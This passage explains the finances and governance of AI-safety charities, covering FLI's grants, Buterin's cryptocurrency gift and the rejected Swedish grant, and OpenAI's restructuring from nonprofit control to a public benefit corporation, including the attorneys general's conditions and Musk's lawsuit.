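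Open Philanthropy gained some influence over the selection before it committed the money. Its adviser Dario Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals at the first stage. Ten advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy praised the panel's decisions but had several complaints about FLI. FLI wanted Open Philanthropy's money as well as its help, which gave FLI a reason to make the applications look good. Its estimate of how many were excellent was too high. FLI also told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was partly to blame. It thought this might also be why so few projects concerned deep learning.

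### What the grants did for the field

AI safety had depended on people at a few small institutes, whom most computer scientists could ignore. FLI's grant winners included Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, its past president Manuela Veloso, and Rossi, president of the main international AI conference. A professor with a grant can hire students and publish in the usual journals, and colleagues are more likely to treat the subject as normal. MIRI also received a grant, so its staff appeared on the same list as researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

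By early 2017 the recipients had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or joined 87 workshops, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). At Russell's urging, the US National Science Foundation had included similar language in one of its calls for proposals. An official there had approached him partly because of the open letter, though it is less clear whether the grants played a part.

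The update is fairly frank, though it is a funder's review of its own grant. Open Philanthropy thought that about eight of the 37 projects had depended on its money, and that six of those had gone fairly well. Eight other grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some academics were describing their existing research as AI safety to win funding. This would not be evident from papers and workshops, since researchers produce both whatever they call their subject. Open Philanthropy later gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to run a second call for technical proposals.

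### Musk as donor and adviser

Musk was already on FLI's advisory board when he made his pledge, so he was both an adviser and a donor, as Peter Thiel was at the Singularity Institute. He also advised CSER at Cambridge, and CSER (2015) called him "CSER advisor Elon Musk" when it announced the gift. Six months later, the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported that CSER and Bostrom's institute would share the grant for the policy centre. The largest award from Musk's programme therefore went to a centre led by another FLI adviser, and part of it went to CSER.

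Outside review made favouritism less likely, though FLI chose the panel. Few people had worked on AI policy by 2015, so a charity with the best-known of them as advisers would have found it hard to avoid funding its own advisers. FLI could have reduced this problem by keeping likely applicants off its advisory board.

Musk went on to help found OpenAI in December 2015 and gave FLI another $4 million in 2021. Tegmark has said that Musk plays no part in FLI's grant decisions. FLI now refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, though the rule as worded does not cover the individuals who own these companies.

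### Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency that it recorded at $665.8 million, in the same month as his much smaller gift to MIRI. FLI had received $481,825 from all its donors the year before. Most of the gift to FLI was in Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose price speculators had driven up that spring.

The market price on the day of the gift can overstate what a charity will receive for a very large holding, as FLI's returns show. That price reflects the much smaller amounts that people trade on an ordinary day. When the charity tries to sell everything, it may run out of buyers at that price, and the market may also fall during the sale.

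| Year | Contributions | Loss on asset sales | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $481,825 | $0 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |
| 2021 | $670,530,459 | $123,558,439 | $16,065,773 | $537,063,467 |
| 2022 | $21,898 | $90,006,069 | $379,048,482 | $11,577,504 |
| 2023 | $4,874,714 | $333,654 | $16,317,712 | $1,207,674 |
| 2024 | $21,136,620 | $0 | $17,399,051 | $5,088,435 |

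FLI lost $213.6 million on sales in 2021 and 2022. If all of this loss came from Buterin's tokens, FLI lost 32% of their recorded value and had about $452 million left. The 2022 accounts include a further fall of $60.8 million that income and spending do not explain, perhaps because some assets lost value before FLI gave them away.

FLI spent less than $200,000 on salaries in 2021 but ended the year with more than half a billion dollars. In 2022 it spent about $360 million more than in either 2021 or 2023. Only about $2 million of the 2022 total went to salaries, so it must have passed most of the gift to other organisations.

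Some of these are evidently closely connected to FLI. FLI describes the gift as partly an endowment, which it says covered the gap between its income and its $17 million of spending in 2024. But FLI began that year with only $1.2 million in net assets. It put its income from individual and new donors at $85,000, while its tax return shows contributions of $21.1 million. The figures for 2023 have a similar gap. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile by an advocacy group, quotes FLI's income as $624,714, exactly $4.25 million less than the contributions on its return. Most likely, a related charity holds the endowment and sends FLI money as needed. FLI's total assets of $6.35 million at the end of 2024 greatly understate what it can spend.

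The size of the gift also took time to become widely known. In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant programme in Buterin's name, and in January 2023 VICE World News still reported that he had donated $25 million.

If FLI had counted Buterin's gift in the public support test, it would have failed. Its total support from 2017 to 2021 was about $681 million, so at most $13.6 million of his gift could have counted as public support. Even with every other gift counted in full, public support would have been 3.9%, below the 10% minimum for the more flexible test. If FLI excluded his gift as an unusual grant, as MIRI apparently did with its windfall that year, the figure could have been as high as 59%. GiveRadar's *Future of Life Institute*, a page on a charity-data site, still lists FLI as publicly supported.

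Buterin's gift was unconditional, and FLI says that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. This gives the institute unusual freedom to criticise technology companies and to plan many years ahead. But because Buterin gave the money all at once, he could not withhold later payments, and FLI had little need to please anyone else. MIRI's anonymous donor of 2021 kept some control by limiting how much the directors could spend each year.

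### The Swedish grant

In August 2022 Tegmark signed a letter to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which the editors of a far-right Swedish news site were setting up. In the letter, FLI said it had approved a $100,000 grant and would transfer the money promptly once the authorities had registered the foundation. Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates racism, found the letter in public files, because the site's editor-in-chief had told county officials about the grant to show that the foundation would have enough money.

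Expo described the site as pro-Nazi. Its editor-in-chief had written on Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020 that hardly anyone dared point out the flaws in the official account of the Holocaust. Another editor had urged readers to vote for the violent Nordic Resistance Movement.

When Expo wrote to Tegmark in mid-December, he replied that FLI had not approved grants to anyone in Scandinavia. He stopped answering after the magazine showed him the letter. His mother had died on the day Expo first contacted him, which may explain his silence. Aguirre confirmed that FLI had paid nothing and referred other questions back to Tegmark, and FLI's lawyers then asked Expo to write to them instead. Expo published its article on 13 January 2023.

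FLI gave a full account five days later in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). It said it vets a proposal and tells the applicant whether it intends to fund it, then makes further checks before offering a contract. The Swedish proposal had passed the early stages in August. FLI rejected it in November, a month before Expo's first questions, after finding that the site endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI had at first taken the site for a right-of-centre paper that opposed nuclear weapons in Sweden. It said labels such as "extremist" had become so common that it had not known which to believe.

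FLI did not pay even after Sweden registered the foundation on 20 October, which met the condition in the letter. This supports FLI's account, but the letter also described the grant as already approved. In the comments on *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, one reader doubted that the later checks normally involved judging whether a grant was a good idea, because an institute that often promised money and then withdrew it would cause applicants a lot of trouble. Others thought that people who had accused FLI of sympathy with Nazis should apologise, and one critic did.

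Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the site, which also carried his podcast. FLI said that the site had never paid him and that the proposal included no money for him. But Tegmark was one of three people on FLI's grants team, and he is Swedish, so he could have read the site himself. FLI did not explain how the foundation came to apply.

FLI promised more internal review of its grants, and outside review in some cases. It would also ask for more information about an unfamiliar organisation's staff and history before taking its proposal further.

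The advisers had no part in the decision, but their names made the story more newsworthy. VICE World News mentioned Musk, Freeman and Alda when it asked Tegmark how FLI could have made such an offer, and Tegmark complained about the attention to Musk. The episode would not have appeared in FLI's American tax return, because charities do not report grants they decide not to pay.

### The board, spending and lobbying

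The five founders still make up the whole board. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*, Tegmark is now chair and Aguirre is president and chief executive. FLI did not pay its directors before 2021. In 2024 it paid Aguirre $474,839, and a related organisation paid Tegmark $457,840. Chita-Tegmark received smaller sums in 2022 and 2023 but nothing in 2024. Tallinn is unpaid but is a donor, and FLI names him as the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. Krakovna is the only director who is neither paid, nor married to someone who is, nor a known donor. FLI has a conflict-of-interest policy, but only the founders can vote on how to apply it.

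FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, of which 49% went to grants to other organisations, 20% to staff, 13% to contractors and professional fees, and 11% to media and outreach. In September 2026, 22 of the 39 staff listed under Aguirre were in its policy team, including specialists on the United Nations, American state governments and trade unions.

FLI still organises public letters, but it now asks for much more than research. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Musk signed again, as did the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, objected that it promoted the priorities of FLI's supporters and ignored harms AI was already causing. In October 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely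 and the public strongly supports it.

If FLI, like MIRI, has chosen the numerical limit on lobbying in section 501(h), it can use for lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. These percentages of its 2024 spending come to $1,019,953, so the maximum would apply, and FLI could use no more than $250,000 of it to urge the public to contact legislators. A larger budget would not raise the limit, though FLI could still spend as much as it liked on general appeals and policy studies.

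## OpenAI: a charity that came to control a company

FLI paid other people to study how to make AI safe. OpenAI, which Elon Musk helped found eleven months after his pledge to FLI, set out to build advanced AI itself. The work cost far more than its donors gave, so in 2019 the charity created a company that could take money from investors. Since then, people with billions of dollars at stake have had reason to weaken the charity's control of the company, a pressure that MIRI and FLI never faced.

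### Purpose, donors and first directors

OpenAI, Inc. filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. According to an extract on Lenz, a fact-checking site, the certificate limited the corporation to charitable and educational purposes under section 501(c)(3). Its specific purpose was to provide funding for "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", which would cover making grants, running a laboratory or owning a company. In 2025, critics and officials cited a version containing the better-known purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", so OpenAI must have amended the original certificate.

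Three days after the filing, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. It applied to the IRS for tax exemption in 2016, according to Mon Valley Independent's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024).

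The announcement named Musk and the start-up investor Sam Altman as co-chairs, but no other directors. Both were also donors, so two of OpenAI's funders had a formal role in running it from the beginning. The other donors were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer; the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel; and three organisations, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. OpenAI also listed five advisers, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Pieter Abbeel and the chief executive of Infosys, Vishal Sikka. The advisers probably did less for OpenAI's reputation than the Singularity Institute's advisers had done for that organisation's, because OpenAI already employed well-known researchers such as Ilya Sutskever.

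The donors had together committed $1 billion, but the charity received much less, according to its tax returns as summarised by Siviq, a site that presents data on non-profits.

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,807,074 | $11,237,676 |
| 2017 | $33,228,665 | $28,668,228 |
| 2018 | $49,968,631 | $51,549,009 |
| 2019 | $31,932,729 | $3,332,917 |
| 2020 | $3,481,784 | $12,990,543 |
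| **Total** | **$132,418,883** | **$107,778,373** |

The charity's revenue over five years, including any income besides gifts, was 13% of the $1 billion commitment. The donors had not necessarily broken their word, since OpenAI had said it expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of the commitment in the next few years. But the $1 billion figure made OpenAI look much richer than it was. At the end of 2018 its net assets were $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks at that year's rate of spending.

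Musk gave $38 million through an intermediary, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In early 2018 he proposed to take control of OpenAI, either by owning most of a new for-profit subsidiary or by merging the organisation into Tesla, his car company. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that year. His donations gave him no right to control the charity, but the refusal meant that OpenAI lost any later donations he might have made.

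### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million in general support over three years. This was twice the total of its four main grants to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

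Open Philanthropy was mainly paying for influence. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if AI transformed society within 20 years, a leading AI laboratory would matter far more than a group that only studied the risks. It knew of two laboratories that were clearly leading the field, OpenAI and DeepMind. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

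Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI as widely as possible. It thought wide distribution might turn out well, but that some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI later published material closer to that view. A director could raise such a disagreement before the organisation made a decision, whereas an outside donor might learn of the decision only afterwards.

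Unlike Thiel, who had only advised the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky could vote on who ran OpenAI. However, he had one vote among several, and he had a duty to cast it in the charity's interest rather than Open Philanthropy's. He also shared responsibility for the charity's decisions, whereas in 2012, as an outsider, he had been free to publish a long criticism of the Singularity Institute.

Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be a leading laboratory, and it had consulted them about the grant. Readers could take the disclosed ties into account when weighing that judgement, but the disclosure didn't give them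 an independent assessment. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the explanation of the grant before Open Philanthropy published it.

The conflict eventually led Karnofsky to resign from OpenAI's board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI and helped to found a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, became a director that year. She had no obligation to represent her former employer, and Open Philanthropy had never announced any right to choose Karnofsky's successor. A donor who wants lasting influence needs bylaws that let it appoint a director, because a personal seat ends when its holder leaves.

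### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI needed investors to pay for the huge amounts of computing power that training large AI models requires, but a charity cannot sell shares in itself. In 2019 it created a subsidiary, OpenAI L.P., which could promise investors a return. In a 2020 filing with California, OpenAI reported that the charity had put tangible and intangible assets into the partnership, whose research was meant to further the charity's mission. The charity's spending fell by 94% between 2018 and 2019, which suggests that most of the work moved to the partnership immediately.

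Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. In return it was to receive a share of future profits up to 100 times its initial investment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, an article by a scholar of non-profits. If that cap applied only to the first $1 billion, Microsoft could have received up to $100 billion on that investment. Profits beyond investors' caps were to go to the charity. A cap this high would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies ever, but its founders thought AGI might make that possible.

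Microsoft had no seat on the charity's board, which controlled the partnership. But OpenAI told California that the charity's officers and a minority of its directors had direct or indirect stakes in the partnership. The charity had no written policy on joint ventures, but it said in its 2020 tax return (Siviq's copy) that it "took extensive steps to safeguard" its tax exemption.

The table sets out how the structure changed.

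| Period | Who did the main work | What investors could earn | How the charity held control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | The charity | Nothing, as there were none | Its board ran the laboratory |
| 2019–2025 | The for-profit subsidiary | Profits up to a cap | Its board controlled the subsidiary |
| Since October 2025 | OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation | Ordinary shareholders' gains, with no cap | Its board appoints the company's directors |

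The charity itself became very small, with revenue of $11,728 in 2021. In 2023 it spent about $2.7 million on charitable programmes, nearly all of it in grants. At the end of 2024 it reported total assets of $14.7 million, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, although investors had valued the company it controlled at $157 billion that October. Its balance sheet made it look like a modest grant-maker because the form has no separate line for the power to appoint the people in charge of a company.

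### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four directors, including Toner and Sutskever, voted to remove him. They did not need the approval of Microsoft or any other investor.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had a stake in the company's future profits, and the value of that stake was at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

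The directors clearly had the legal power to make the decision, and the charity still controlled the company afterwards. But that power did not help them get anyone to accept the decision. The company's most valuable asset was its skilled employees, who could work elsewhere. If they had left, the directors would have been in charge of a laboratory with no staff. The board had also explained itself so briefly that outsiders had little reason to support it.

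### The plan to remove the charity's control

Investors gained more leverage in late 2024 by providing $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed a conversion in which the charity would give up its absolute control and keep only the influence that came with its shares. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*, OpenAI argued that it needed more capital than anyone had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary equity.

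Former employees, charities and trade unions were among those who objected. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a 2025 appeal to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, argued that controlling the company was part of the charity's purpose. If the charity existed to make AGI benefit everyone, the ability to direct a leading AI company served that purpose better than cash. The letter concluded that giving up control would breach the directors' duties and exceed their legal powers, whatever price the charity received.

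In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) replied that its founders had chosen a charity as the best way to pursue the mission, and that the structure had since evolved to pursue it against competitors focused on private gain. If OpenAI could not raise as much money as its rivals, the charity would control a laboratory with little effect on how AI developed. This is a serious argument for finding investors, but a weak one for giving up control, unless investors would otherwise refuse to fund OpenAI.

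On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the proposal and said that the non-profit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, chairman of the board, credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The legal scholar Jill Horwitz asked who would choose the company's directors in future and whether investors would have a say. Michael Dorff, another law professor, explained that a majority of ordinary shares would keep the charity in charge only "for a while", because the company could issue more shares. A special class of stock with the right to elect the board would keep it in charge for longer, and OpenAI later chose a version of this.

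### Why the attorneys general had a say

A charity's directors may exchange one asset for another, but the value has to stay in the charity and serve its purpose. They could sell a laboratory for a fair price and spend the proceeds on charitable work, but they could not sell it to investors for less than it is worth or keep shares in it as a reward. State attorneys general enforce this on the public's behalf.

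Delaware had authority over OpenAI because the charity was incorporated there. Its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware non-profits, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California supervises charitable assets within the state even if they belong to a corporation from elsewhere. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024, and her counterpart Rob Bonta conducted one for California. Either could have gone to court, and OpenAI faced a deadline from its investors, so both were in a strong position to ask for changes.

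The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to decide whether the charity was getting enough for what it gave up, which included its claim on any profits above the caps. Nobody could confidently value a claim on the profits of a future AGI. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired her own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. In its agreement with OpenAI, California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair or reasonable for the charity (California Attorney General, 2025). Neither office included a valuation in its published terms, so outsiders cannot check the price.

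### The terms of October 2025

The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a business whose directors must consider interests besides those of shareholders. The foundation received about 26% of the company and rights to further shares. Microsoft got about 27%, which left roughly 47% for employees and other investors. The main conditions that the two states obtained, and the limits on each, follow.

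| Subject | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company's board | The foundation alone appoints the directors, and it can remove them | This lasts only while the foundation keeps its special "Class N" stock |
| Mission | The company has the same mission, and the foundation must approve any change | California gets 21 days' notice of a change but has no automatic veto |
| Safety and security | Company directors may consider only the mission | On other subjects they can weigh shareholders' interests |
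| Product releases | A committee of the foundation can halt a release, even one that meets OpenAI's risk thresholds | Only the committee's chair has to stay off the company's board |
| Help for the foundation | The company must provide technology and staff support free of charge | The foundation must reasonably need them for its mission |

The foundation must also agree before the company sells most of its assets or, with some exceptions, creates other shares that carry a vote for directors. It could therefore sell all of its ordinary shares to pay for grants and still choose the company's board, whereas a founder who sells off his shares in a business normally loses control of it.

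Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee that can halt releases. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and, unlike an ordinary adviser, has a right to the same information as its directors, including on safety.

California secured regular meetings with both bodies and can hire experts, at the foundation's expense, to examine a major change. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. But if the foundation decided to surrender its Class N stock, Bonta's successors would have only three weeks to study the decision and persuade a court to stop it.

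### Whether the charity lost control

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman is an obvious counterexample, although a board whose decision was reversed in five days may be slow to try again. Weissman's view has stronger support in the overlap between the two boards. By mid-2026 most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). A director who approves a product for the company may later have to decide, for the foundation, whether the people who approved it should keep their posts.

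The states anticipated this problem. They required that, within a year of the recapitalisation, at least two foundation directors, one of them Kolter, have no seat on the company's board. Two directors can ask difficult questions and make sure the minutes record the answers, but they cannot outvote the rest. Directors who serve on both boards must also take yearly training in their separate duties from outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer.

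The foundation's wealth creates another difficulty, because it now owns ordinary shares and gains when the company's share price rises. At the end of 2025 its equity was worth $140.2 billion. If its safety committee held back an important model and the shares fell 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion, many times the total it has given away. The old charity also had a financial interest in the company, but only in profits above very high caps, which the company might never have made.

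The scholar in *Business Standard* also found that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return for 2024. This is a poor sign of the company's priorities, but it probably has little legal effect. The purpose that critics quoted from the certificate does not contain the word, and the conditions on safety bind OpenAI more tightly than a phrase on a tax form could.

On its structure page, OpenAI presents the result as good for its charitable foundation, which still controls the company and now shares in its growth. Before the deal, the foundation had about $14 million and a claim on profits that might never arrive. It now has shares it can sell, and its powers are set out in documents that state officials can enforce. The company can also raise money on ordinary terms, so the laboratory the foundation controls is less likely to fall behind.

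Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, reviewed the final documents. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, mainly because the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety questions. The group still thought the restructuring contrary to the charity's mission. Catherine Bracy, another critic who had read the documents, pressed American financial regulators to look into the Class N stock before the company sold shares to the public. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), she pointed out that this stock would let the foundation control the board even without its 26% stake. Her view that investors need a warning about this control suggests that it is more than a formality.

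The foundation formally kept the decisive power and became far richer, though it gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. The new terms protect it well against investors who might try to take control, but much less against its own directors if they come to see the company's success and the mission as the same thing.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, when he already owned a competing AI company, xAI. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a charity that they then used for private profit. He asked the court to remove the two men and dismantle the for-profit company. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion, which would have gone to the non-profit rather than to him, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR.

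Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

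Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The cut-off for the harm he alleged fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. He testified that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so closely involved in its early operations should have known much sooner. His own 2018 proposal for a for-profit subsidiary made his account harder to believe.

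The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, a point Musk stressed in The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. He said he would appeal, and warned that the result would set a precedent for looting charities. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk's motives may well have been mixed, but the money he demanded would have gone to the charity. The outcome shows how little a donor can rely on the courts, because a charity can change gradually over several years, and by the time a donor is sure that it has gone wrong, the deadline for a claim may have passed. The attorneys general, who acted while OpenAI's plan was still a proposal, obtained far more than Musk did.

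### The foundation in 2026

At the end of 2025 the foundation's interest in the company was worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. This made the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The dollar figures come from its tax return, which the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts.

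The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation's first large round of grants was "an embarrassingly small amount of money". Most of the foundation's wealth is in shares, which it must sell before it can spend the money, and it received them only two months before the year ended. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

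The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, not a private foundation. A private foundation must normally distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would exceed $8 billion, and normally cannot keep as much as 26% of a company's voting shares. The Foundation is free of these rules because it belongs to a category that Congress designed for charities with broad public support, although its wealth comes almost entirely from a single business.

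The foundation began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and still had none by mid-year. Meanwhile, the company was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, the company added the heads of two banks to its board in July: David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY Mellon, who was to lead the audit committee.
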